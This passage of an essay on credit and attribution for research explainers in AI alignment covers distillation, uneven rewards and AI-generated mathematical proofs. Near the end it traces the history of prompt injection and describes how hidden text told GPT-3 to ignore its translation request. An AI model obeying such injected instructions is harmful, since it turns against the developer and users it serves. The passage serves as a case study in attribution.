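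Silence is also poor evidence that researchers fear losing credit. Some alignment researchers keep ideas private because they think publication would speed up dangerous AI, and others because they speak for an organization. In 2022, some people disliked writing related-work sections because they felt forced to share credit. This is closer to a fear of losing credit, but they were complaining about citing other researchers, not about explaining ideas.

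A survey could separate the motives better by asking alignment researchers about the last explainer they considered but didn't write, with lack of time and safety concerns among the possible reasons alongside the three fears. It could also ask originators how many citations they expect to lose to someone else's explainer. Their answers could then be compared with what happened to similar papers, as Hill and Stein did for proteins.

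## Does hope of gaining credit lead people to write explainers?

Two influential essays, one about research in general and one about alignment, argue that too few people write explainers. We might expect ambitious researchers to write many, because people often credit an idea to whoever explained it. Writing explainers should therefore be a good way to earn credit, and it doesn't require a new result.

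### Why are good explanations scarce?

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compare learning a field to climbing a mountain that every generation makes taller. Tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make the climb easier, but researchers produce few good ones, and newcomers take the difficulty for granted. Olah and Carter call this missing work research debt. Its opposite is distillation, turning scattered or difficult research into a clear explanation, which they think can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They write that a healthy field needs people who specialize in distillation, but that "almost no one" does.

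Olah and Carter argue that researchers write few explainers mainly because it isn't worth their while to take time away from getting results. Some researchers want their work to look difficult or don't want competitors to catch up, but in Olah and Carter's experience most good researchers don't care much about this. Olah and Carter also don't think researchers dislike explaining. Many people would like to specialize in distillation, but they have no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models, because other researchers don't count it as a real contribution.

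They also give a simple account of why the shortage is wasteful. Suppose N people in a field are all trying to understand each other. Each person's effort is roughly

a + bN

where a is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and b is the effort of understanding one other person's. More work on explanations raises a and lowers b. In a field of 500 people, for example, a writer who spends 20 extra hours on an explanation and saves each of the others half an hour saves them about 250 hours in total. But the writer pays for all of the extra work and gets none of the saving. Credit is one way for readers to pay the writer back, and if they don't, there will be too few good explanations even though everyone wants them.

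Wentworth (2022), in *Call For Distillers*, thought many technical alignment researchers were "bad-to-mediocre" at making their ideas intelligible, and that even the good writers published more slowly because explaining takes so much work. One of his own posts appeared about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics, and he still didn't think he had explained it very well. He saw room for two kinds of specialist. An independent distiller would explain other people's published research, while an adjunct distiller would work with one researcher or a small team and regularly write up their thinking.

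Wentworth called such work a "very legible job", meaning that a newcomer could soon have good examples to show in a grant application. He didn't say that it is poorly rewarded. In his account, few people have the necessary skill, especially the ability to invent examples and to find the intuitive story behind a mathematical argument. More credit should bring more good explainers if Olah and Carter are right, but if Wentworth is right, it will bring more attempts, many of them poor.

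Later events give Wentworth some support. In 2022, organizers ran a distillation contest for students and a distillation practicum, and SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, included distillation in its work. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", because most of the writers weren't yet skilled. The reviewer also pointed out that a contest mostly produces distillations, whereas Wentworth had called for distillers. Too few people were doing this as a job even that August, when *Another call for EA distillers* asked for a person or small team to summarize important ideas from effective altruism, a movement that has funded much alignment work.

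### A few large rewards

One possible answer to the puzzle is that a few popularizers get nearly all the credit. Suppose that 100 people each write an explainer. One of them earns 500 units of credit, nine earn 20 each, and the other ninety earn 1 each. The mean is

(500 + 9 × 20 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 7.7

but the median is 1. Without the most successful writer, the mean would be about 2.7. Someone who has heard only of the most successful writer will think that explaining pays extremely well, and most of the people who have tried it will disagree.

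Whether these odds should put off a new writer depends on what else the writer could do. Suppose the same effort would produce a minor research paper that reliably earns 3 units. The explainer still earns more on average, but the first few units, which might help someone get a job, are probably worth more than the four-hundredth. If the value of credit grows with its square root, the explainer is worth only as much as a guaranteed 2.3 units, and the writer should choose the paper. Even someone who writes ten explainers has about a one in three chance of earning only one unit from each, if the odds are the same every time.

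These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how credit for alignment explainers is distributed. Readership, at least, is probably very uneven. Olah and Carter report that Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, which very few people who write about research can match.

But uneven rewards can't explain the shortage by themselves, because the rewards for research papers are uneven too. A small share of papers gets a large share of the citations, yet researchers still write enormous numbers of them. Long odds also attract some people, which helps explain why there are so many aspiring novelists. The important difference may be that researchers can list a paper among their publications even if nobody cites it, while they may get no credit for an explainer that nobody reads.

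### Recognition that doesn't lead to a job

A popularizer may be well known to readers and still have little to show a hiring committee. Olah and Carter's remedy was to make explainers look more like papers. *Research Debt* appeared in the online journal Distill. According to Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), Olah and others launched the journal to combat research debt in machine learning. The essay has a permanent identifier, a note on which author did what, and a reference for other writers to copy. Distill gave writers a kind of credit that universities recognize, but it depended on volunteer editors, who got much less of that credit for their work. In 2021 the journal went on hiatus, and its editors mentioned burnout.

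Recognition can also come without formal publication. Bessis never published his "brightest mathematical idea" in a journal, but other mathematicians have cited the preprint dozens of times, sometimes in prestigious papers. He isn't really sad about not publishing it, but a mathematician who needed a first job might be, since some hiring committees would notice the lack of a journal publication before the citations.

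The alignment field seems to treat explaining somewhat better than universities do. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the two grantmakers Wentworth suggested, has paid for some of Robert Miles's videos. Wentworth named Miles as an example of an independent distiller and said the videos, though meant for a wider audience, had been useful to people in the field. His example of an adjunct distiller was Mark Xu, who had written up some of Evan Hubinger's and Paul Christiano's thinking. Wentworth believed Xu had done this in order to do technical research later, and he expected many others to do the same.

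Someone who writes explainers as a way into research hopes for credit mainly from the few researchers who can offer a job or a recommendation, and cares little about public recognition. This career path also helps explain why good distillers are scarce, since many who take it will stop writing explainers at about the time they become good at it. Wentworth thought that people who specialized in distillation for the long term would become better at it, but they would have to turn down the research jobs that their early explainers had earned them.

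The gap between public recognition and professional credit therefore explains more of the puzzle than uneven rewards do. It explains why people admire good explanations but seldom write them, and why the number of explainers rises when a training program makes distillation part of its work. Still, much of the evidence is opinion from people who were campaigning for more distillation and had reason to emphasize how poorly it is rewarded.

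### Credit that comes late

The credit may also arrive too late to influence anyone's decision to write an explainer. Citations and reputation build up over years, while someone on a one-year grant may need to apply for the next one within months. If a fifth of the credit in the invented example arrived in the first year, the average writer would have about 1.5 units to show in the application.

Uncertainty about the reward further weakens the incentive to write explainers. Olah and Carter mention a "strange kind of informal support" for people who work on distillation. Olah had benefited from it a great deal, but they describe it as unreliable and not widely advertised, and therefore hard to build a career on. It couldn't motivate people who didn't know it existed. Olah could find out about it because he had already succeeded, so it did little to encourage people who were wondering whether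 to start.

Contests avoid most of the delay, since they have deadlines and announce the winners soon afterwards. The wave of distillations in 2022 fits the idea that people respond to quick, definite rewards. But the organizers also gave students suggestions, feedback or company, and told them the work was useful, so it is hard to know which of these led people to write. A better test would be to offer some writers a modest payment on completion and others a larger one that depended on later citations, then compare what they wrote.

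### What else makes people write?

Many people would write explainers even if they got no credit for them, because explaining something is a good way to learn it. One alignment researcher spent their first few months in the field on unoriginal teaching material and called it "a great way to learn". After a later five-month writing project, the researcher suspected that no reader would learn as much from the results as the researcher had from writing them. Lilian Weng, a machine-learning researcher whose long blog posts are widely used as introductions, likewise describes her blog as a record of her learning notes. Her posts also include a reference for readers to copy, so she evidently doesn't mind being cited.

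Explaining can also lead to research. The forum post *the benefits of distillation in research* describes how reviewing earlier work and trying to clarify it can suggest new ways to examine a problem. On this view, a distiller is partly preparing to become an originator. The writer may still be motivated by credit, but expects it from the next paper rather than the explainer.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and blogger at the University of Texas, was unusually frank about why he wrote one of his explanations. In 2009 he and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and in November 2026 an AI system proved it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that so many old problems were now being solved that he couldn't write about each one, but that he could hardly avoid this one because his name was on it. He added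 a version "for dummies", partly to correct what people were saying on Twitter. Its last item was that his prediction had been right, "so you should listen to me more in the future!"

Aaronson was joking only about the size of the reward. He was entitled to credit for the conjecture, and he didn't claim the proof. His post suggests that hope of credit may have more effect on which ideas people explain than on whether they explain any. A writer with time for one post a week will tend to choose a subject they already have a stake in, so ideas from people with no connection to a popular writer may go unexplained.

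Olah is the clearest example of someone in alignment who became known partly by explaining and has described what it brought him: readers, informal support and a great deal of satisfaction. He and Carter are careful to cite earlier writing by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and the anthropologist David Graeber on "interpretive labor", which they use to mean the effort that goes into making an idea understood. They don't discuss whether readers credit Olah with other people's ideas. Some laureates admitted receiving this kind of credit when the sociologist Zuckerman interviewed them, but nobody seems to have interviewed popularizers such as Neel Nanda and Miles in the same way.

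Such interviews would leave out everyone whose explainers found no readers, and successful writers may remember loving the subject but forget hoping for a job. An account from somebody less well known is therefore useful. In *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), a blogger who liked going back and forth over familiar material thought they could have succeeded in a profession that valued distillation, and admitted that their enthusiasm for Olah and Carter's proposal was "mostly pure self-interest". They wrote that the existing external rewards were so poor that only love of the subject made sense as a motive. This blogger already wrote for love and would probably have done more if it could have led to a career. That is one person's guess about their own behavior, but it fits Olah and Carter's argument better than Wentworth's.

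### When an AI model has the idea

In April 2022, a reader of Wentworth's post asked when language models would be able to do distillation. Models can now draft an explanation of almost any paper in minutes, which could reduce the credit people get for explaining. They also produce results that people then have to explain, which could increase it. The evidence for both comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI has changed research especially quickly.

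Readers may see little reason to credit a person for an explainer that a model could have written. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes judging a paper's human contribution by subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. The author would keep credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts, organizing a theory and taking responsibility for the result.

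Under this rule, a plain summary would earn no credit, but an explainer that recast the idea could still earn a lot. Olah and Carter were describing the second kind when they wrote that good explanations often transform the idea. Guo is one mathematician writing about research papers, and the rule would be hard to apply because what AI can reproduce changes from month to month. But if readers adopt it, people who write for credit will have less reason to write routine explainers and more reason to attempt difficult ones.

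AI's part in originating results has grown quickly. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Aaronson as writing that AI almost certainly couldn't yet write a whole research paper that was correct and good, though it could help an expert get unstuck. Fourteen months later, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported on a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song about minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The paper gives a method for finding one that takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers already had a method that fast, but it relied on random choices. The best method without them was very slightly slower, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years trying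 to improve on it.

Khanna and his co-authors write that their paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal intellectual intervention from people. They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. This is largely a distiller's work, but it put their names on a paper that settles a problem open for decades. They fully disclosed the model's role, so a careful reader won't be misled. But a later writer who cites the paper for the algorithm will probably give only the three names, and the model's part could be lost after a retelling or two, as Ana's name was.

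A language model found an argument about the six-dimensional sphere, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge publicized it. Quanta Magazine and one of the experts it quoted nevertheless called it "Alpöge's proof". Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, wrote a note that streamlines and clarifies the argument, and said he had done all the computations he needed to convince himself, but the proof doesn't carry his name. In this case, the first person to announce the result got more credit than the person who made it easier to follow, so explaining an AI's idea well doesn't guarantee credit for it.

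Being first may also mean less when everyone can ask the same model. Scientific American reported that two teams submitted papers on the same day proving the same result in quantum cryptography. Both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Neither team can claim much priority, and readers who prefer one paper will probably do so because it is clearer or because they know its authors.

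On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that people seemed to understand almost none of the proofs yet, and that a race to understand them had begun. Moshkovitz, who had worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as Aaronson had known her, told him that its proof read like something written by a person on psychedelics, with a lot of name-dropping of earlier work. A clear account of that proof would be valuable to many researchers, and its writer would not be competing for a job with the model that produced the proof.

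Whether that person will receive formal credit depends on rules mathematicians are still arguing about. An advisory group of mathematicians, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), describes the traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, check it and take responsibility for it. If a paper is important, its authors are also expected to travel and explain it to colleagues. But a person can now prompt a model and get an argument they can't understand or verify. The first person able to do what mathematicians expect of an author may then be someone who had no part in producing the proof.

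Most publishers don't allow AI tools as authors, because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper. The blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) discusses a paper that lists "OpenAI" as its only author and concerns a famous problem of Paul Erdős's. A researcher at the company had objected to singling out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof, because he credited the result to the whole company. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, affirms "the humanity of authorship". But according to *Quick clarification on authorship*, several mathematicians declined to sign because they thought an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author.

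The question of how to credit AI now comes up often. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share had risen from 4 percent in April 2026. By August, 6 percent of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. People who verify and clarify an AI's work may get the credit by default if only people can be authors. If companies or models can be authors too, those people may only be named in the acknowledgments, which would give them less reason to verify and clarify the work.

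Some mathematicians want to reward understanding directly. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to move their profession away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They propose that departments hire people partly on the evidence of talks, discussions, mentoring and collaborative work, and they call for new forms of exposition. This would give popularizers the professional credit that Olah and Carter found missing, but hiring committees that have relied on publication lists for decades may be slow to change.

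Students at the California Institute of Technology have tried something similar on a small scale. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. Several thousand people signed a letter against it, which warned among other things that AI companies would take credit for talented undergraduates' work. The organizers and some of the critics then agreed that teams would look for new proofs of old results instead. One student began listing existing proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one of more than 250 pages that fills an entire journal issue. After 40 hours of work, some teams would spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors. By late October, about 2,000 people had applied to take part or to judge, which is encouraging, though some may have applied while the event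 was still about open problems.

These cases may be a poor guide to alignment. The model's part in a proof is often easy to identify, and a computer can check the proof before anyone understands it. An alignment argument usually has no such check, so the person who explains it must also persuade readers to take it seriously. That should give people more opportunity to earn credit by explaining. But it also makes it harder to tell how much of the argument came from the model, which a writer hoping for credit has little reason to disclose.

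## When does misplaced credit do harm, and how can an explainer prevent it?

When a writer gets credit for someone else's idea, it isn't obvious that anyone loses much. The idea is the same whoever gets the credit, and more people may now know about it.

### The case for leaving credit where it falls

In his 1968 paper, Merton agreed with the laureates that the Matthew effect is unfair to individual scientists. But he argued that it may still help science, because a famous name gets new work noticed. Scientists had far more to read than they could manage. Any one chemist read about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and psychologists picked an article because of its author 15 to 23 percent of the time. Merton also thought that fame could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because readers expect a famous scientist's paper to be important, so they read it carefully and get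 more out of it.

Merton thought that deferring to an author's reputation when judging a manuscript held knowledge back. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once turned down a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it. But Merton wrote that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees were guilty of such deference.

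The benefit Merton describes comes from attention, and a famous writer can draw attention to an idea while naming its originator. If Ben is famous, his explainer will bring readers to Ana's idea whether or not it mentions her. Merton's argument is a good reason for famous people to explain other people's ideas, but it doesn't justify crediting them with having had those ideas first.

Strevens (2006), in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, claims that the Matthew effect allocates credit fairly. Heesen (2016) explains in *Academic superstars* that, on this view, an eminent scientist earns the extra recognition because their name makes a paper more trustworthy. Strevens had written in 2003 that it seems fair to reward scientists in proportion to what they contribute to society.

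Together, these claims make a fairly strong argument. A finding helps society only if other people rely on it. A scientist's record of success gives them a reason to, and an unknown scientist with the same finding doesn't have that record yet. If 70 of the 100 laboratories that could use a finding would trust it from a laureate, but only 40 would trust it from a beginner, the laureate's paper would do 75 percent more good. By Strevens's standard, the laureate would then deserve more credit for the same experiment. Laureates who feel they get too much credit may be comparing only the experiments.

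Heesen's objection is that a record of success can come from luck. Suppose that a scientist becomes famous if five experiments in a row succeed. Good scientists succeed 80 percent of the time and average ones 50 percent, and only one scientist in a hundred is good. The chance that a famous scientist is a good one is then

(0.01 × 0.8⁵) / (0.01 × 0.8⁵ + 0.99 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.10

These numbers are invented, but Heesen proves that the chance can be as small as one likes if good scientists are rare enough. This weakens Strevens's argument but doesn't refute it, because a famous scientist in the example is still about ten times as likely to be good as a randomly chosen one. Readers therefore have some reason to trust the name, though much less than they may think. Heesen also argues that nobody can find out how many famous academics were merely lucky, because other academics have to judge the quality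 of their work and fame affects that judgment. Anonymous reviewing would presumably reduce this problem.

Even if Strevens is right, his argument only partly covers popularizers. If Ben is a respected researcher who has checked Ana's reasoning, his explainer gives readers a new reason to believe her, and he deserves credit for that. We could call this vouching and count it as a sixth contribution, alongside stating, arguing for, naming, formalizing and demonstrating an idea. But Ben can vouch for the idea just as well while crediting it to Ana. Strevens's argument also applies less to someone who is famous only for explaining things clearly, since that isn't a record of being right. And it doesn't support crediting Feynman with "shut up and calculate", because he apparently never vouched for the phrase.

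### Is a better version a new contribution?

A different defense is that the person who expresses an idea well contributes something the originator didn't. Erik Hoel makes a version of it in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads and changes somewhat as genes do. Hoel owns a 1972 book by Gregory Bateson with a question on its back cover about whether a kind of natural selection lets some ideas live and others die. Hoel thinks Dawkins formulated the idea best by far, but got the credit mainly because the name works so well and his book sold so many copies. He considers whether we should stop separating ideas from the way people express them, and worry less about attribution.

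His own experience is a good argument against that. One of his co-authors had published a measure of causation in 2003. Other researchers published similar measures in 2008 and 2012 without citing it, and a draft later sent to a journal's reviewers proposed the same one. Each group may have expressed the idea well, but knowing about the first paper could have saved them work or helped them go further.

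Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, describe a case in which the explainer clearly deserved a lot of credit. Social scientists use a checkerboard model, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, to show how segregated neighborhoods can form even if nobody wants much segregation. James Sakoda had started on such models in a dissertation twenty years earlier, and published his in the same journal as Schelling, one issue before him. Schelling then wrote a book for a wide audience and encouraged readers to try the model on a table. They saw the clusters appear and talked about the model as his discovery. Rainer Hegselmann, the historian of the episode, concluded that nobody had done anything wrong.

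Schelling's book was a real contribution, and the field might have ignored the model without it. But his model amounts to a special case of one of Sakoda's, so people who know only Schelling's have missed the more general one.

### What originators lose

Credit matters most to people who have little of it yet, such as the beginners in Hill and Stein's study of lost races to publish. But those beginners lost credit to rivals who had done the same work, which is different from losing it to someone who explained the beginners' work.

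Misplaced credit can't have ended Douglas Prasher's work on the glowing jellyfish protein GFP, though people often tell his sad story as one of lost credit. He was the first scientist to clone GFP, which researchers attach to other proteins to see where they go in a cell. He gave up his work on it for lack of funding, long before three other people shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on GFP. Nautilus recounts how those looking for Prasher found him driving a courtesy van for a Toyota dealership in Alabama.

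Lost motivation is easier to document. Merton mentions that Gregor Mendel refused to publish his later results because he was so disappointed by the silence that met his papers on heredity. Rubin and Schneider quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who saw himself as an outsider and wrote, "I would get no shred of recognition that I did not force." He responded by becoming more competitive. But Mendel's readers ignored his work rather than crediting it to someone else, and Wiener was describing what he expected. Nobody seems to have documented an alignment researcher who left the field or stopped publishing because another person got the credit. It may still have happened, since someone who quietly gives up leaves little evidence.

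### What readers lose

Readers who never hear of the originator are unlikely to read the original argument, which may contain warnings that later versions leave out. For example, a summary of utility indifference that stops after the formula could leave readers thinking the method solves the shutdown problem, though the original paper proves that it doesn't.

Missing credit can also make one source look like several. Suppose a reader gives some claim about AI a 20 percent chance of being true, and thinks an expert is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing it from one expert should raise the reader's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43 percent. Hearing it from three experts who reached it independently should raise the odds to 27:4, or 87 percent. But if two of the three were only repeating the third, the reader should stay at 43 percent. If those two don't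 credit their source, the reader can't tell which probability is right.

Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, for example, all wrote about the intelligence explosion, and a reader could think each had discovered it independently. All three mention Good, so anyone who checks can see that they shared a source and count only what each added. Conversely, two research groups worked out how to learn behavior from human preferences in 2011, apparently without copying each other. Crediting only one hides a small piece of evidence that the approach was a natural one.

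Nobody has measured how often alignment researchers double-count arguments this way. The risk is probably higher than in an experimental science, where researchers can repeat an experiment, because people often judge arguments about future AI partly by how many thoughtful people accept them.

### Who never gets heard

Rubin and Schneider built a model to show that some people will get too little credit even if everyone tries to credit whoever was first. It starts with four scientists who all know each other. Others join one at a time until there are 100, and each forms four links. Newcomers prefer people who already have many links, so the probability that a newcomer links to scientist i is

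pᵢ = dᵢ / Σdⱼ

where dᵢ is the number of links i has and the sum covers everyone already in the network. The scientists who joined early therefore tend to have the most links.

Two scientists then make the same discovery independently. A third, picked at random, credits whichever of them is closer in the network. The rest, one at a time, each copy the nearest person who already has an opinion. A discoverer credited by at least two-thirds of the scientists gets the prestige, and otherwise the contest is a tie. Rubin and Schneider ran 1,000 contests on each of 100 networks. The older members usually did better, because news of their discoveries traveled faster.

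In the next version, one group was rare at first and joined in larger numbers later. Its members were just as likely to make discoveries, and nobody was prejudiced against them. When a member of each group made the same discovery, the one from the established group won 42.3 percent of the contests and lost 16.7 percent, and the rest were ties.

Rubin and Schneider then let the oldest scientists retire and gave newcomers some preference for people from their own group. The value to newcomer k of a link with scientist i became

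vᵢₖ = H × sᵢₖ / Σsⱼₖ + (1 − H) × dᵢ / Σdⱼ

Here sᵢₖ is 1 if the two belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, and H is the strength of the preference. When the newer group grew to half the community, its disadvantage soon disappeared, and for a while it had a small advantage. When it grew only to a tenth and H was high, the disadvantage could last indefinitely.

Misplaced credit can also affect what a community discovers. In a final version, the scientists chose between two research programs, and the best split was 70 people in the more promising one and 30 in the other. Once the scientists also considered whether people like them got credit in each program, the community quickly moved away from that split.

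The percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from data on any real field. Nobody in the model reads the two papers to judge which is better, and nobody changes their mind. Real communities also have prejudices that the model leaves out. Doleac and colleagues cite studies in which men were less likely than women to cite papers by women, and in which referees rated identical papers higher if they thought a man had written them. The model shows that a gap could remain even if those prejudices disappeared.

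One of Rubin and Schneider's historical cases shows how much harm this can do. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that supposedly ruled out any deterministic theory beneath quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann found a flaw in it in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the flaw again in 1964 and got the credit. Bell was better known, and he also had the advantage that physicists by then had a working theory of the kind the proof was supposed to exclude. Hermann could only say that one might exist. Still, physicists could have known about the flaw almost thirty years earlier.

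Someone who publishes an alignment idea outside the main forums and laboratories is in much the same position as the latecomers in the model. The writer of a popular explainer is at the other extreme, connected to hundreds of readers who will mostly repeat whichever name they hear first. If that writer looks for earlier sources before deciding whom to credit, all of those readers benefit.

### How to check a credit

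The amount of checking should depend on who could get hurt. The author of a recent forum post could miss out on a job if someone else gets the credit, but misattributing an old saying harms almost nobody. Four steps should be enough for most explainers.

1. Split the idea into its contributions, and write down separately who stated it, argued for it, named it, made it precise and demonstrated it. Vale and Hyman make a similar but simpler division for biology in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, between disclosing a discovery and having other scientists validate it.

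2. Search for earlier statements under other names. Describe the idea in ordinary words and search for those, then try the vocabulary of neighboring fields and follow the references in the oldest text that turns up. Open every candidate and read the passage, because it may not contain what people claim, as Mermin found with the two chemists who had supposedly named the Matthew effect.

3. Ask the likely originator where the idea came from, who else was discussing it and whether any dated drafts or messages survive. These questions are better than "Did you invent this?", which invites a yes. Treat the answer as evidence and not as a ruling, since people misremember such things, as Yudkowsky did with "corrigibility".

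4. Write a short dated note that says who did what and what is still uncertain. The date tells later readers how old the search is, and makes it easier to correct the note when someone finds an earlier source.

The note should sit near the idea's first appearance in the explainer, because a correction elsewhere may do little good. Biologists credit Ernst Mayr with the distinction between proximate causes, such as the mechanism behind an animal's behavior, and ultimate causes, such as the reason it evolved. Rubin and Schneider cite a 2011 article that points out that someone else had drawn the distinction in the 1930s but still calls it "Mayr's distinction". This was sensible, since readers know it by that name. An explainer can use the familiar name too, if it also explains what the named person did.

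### An example: prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software that passes outside text to a language model. The attacker hides instructions in the text, and the model follows them instead of the developer's. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the website runs them. People often associate prompt injection with the software developer Simon Willison, who popularized the name.

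Willison did only part of the work on prompt injection, and he never hid that. His post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) begins with examples that Riley Goodside had just posted on Twitter. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text told the model to ignore the request and write something silly, and the model did. Goodside then tried to prevent this by adding warnings to the prompt. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022), published four days after Willison's post, also separated their contributions, crediting Goodside with demonstrating the attack and Willison with naming it.

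There are earlier claims to both the name and the discovery. On 13 May 2022, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether one could do the equivalent of SQL injection to services built on GPT-3, "like, a prompt-injection attack?" Willison later quoted this message on his blog and credited its writer with coining the term "four months before I did". So he no longer claims to have been first with either. He may well have thought of the name independently, because anyone who knew about SQL injection could have made the same comparison.

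The security company Preamble has an even earlier claim. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* describes how the company first e-mailed OpenAI privately about the flaw on 3 May 2022. Preamble has an interest in having been first, and it published this account only after the attack had become well known, but OpenAI could presumably contradict the date if it were wrong. The AI Incident Database also lists a research paper on handcrafted attacks against language models, which appeared in early September 2022, shortly before Goodside's examples. People from Preamble were among its authors, so the paper and the e-mail shouldn't count as two independent discoveries.

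Even a simple date can need checking. Willison's post of 12 September places Goodside's examples on the day before, while a copy of the post in AI Incident Database's *Report 2093* shows 12 September on Goodside's message. The difference is probably due to time zones. A finished note could read:

> The security company Preamble says it privately reported the prompt injection flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. On 13 May, Twitter user @himbodhisattva publicly suggested such an attack and used the name "prompt injection". People from Preamble co-wrote a paper on related attacks, which appeared in early September. Riley Goodside drew wide attention to the attack with examples on 11 or 12 September, and Simon Willison popularized the name in a blog post on 12 September. Willison has since credited @himbodhisattva with using it first. As of December 2026, it is uncertain whether Goodside or Willison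 had seen the May message, and whether anyone found the flaw before Preamble did.

The third step could improve this note. Goodside and Willison could say whether they had seen the message, and OpenAI could say whether anyone had reported the flaw before May.

Willison did about as much as someone who names an idea can to credit others, but it hasn't entirely worked. A podcast episode about him, Heavybit's *Ep. #39, Simon Willison*, has the subtitle "I Coined Prompt Injection". That is true if he came up with the name independently, but someone who reads only the subtitle will probably assume that nobody had used the name before him, and perhaps that he discovered the attack.

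### Asking an AI for the source

A language model can make the search much quicker, especially by suggesting other names for an idea, but it can also name an originator without any basis. If a writer asks a model who originated 100 ideas, and it gives the right name for 60, a wrong name for 24 and no name for 16, the writer will have 84 names, of which nearly three in ten are wrong. A model that can search the web may do better, but many ideas have no recorded originator, and any name given for those is a guess.

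Language models also tend to cite sources that people already cite a lot, as *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (2023) described early on, so a wrong guess will often be someone famous. Models can miss sources even when they search, as Claude did with one of the early paperclip messages. It is safer to ask a model for candidate texts and alternative search terms than for a name, and then to open each text and check its date and wording. Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same popular explainer.
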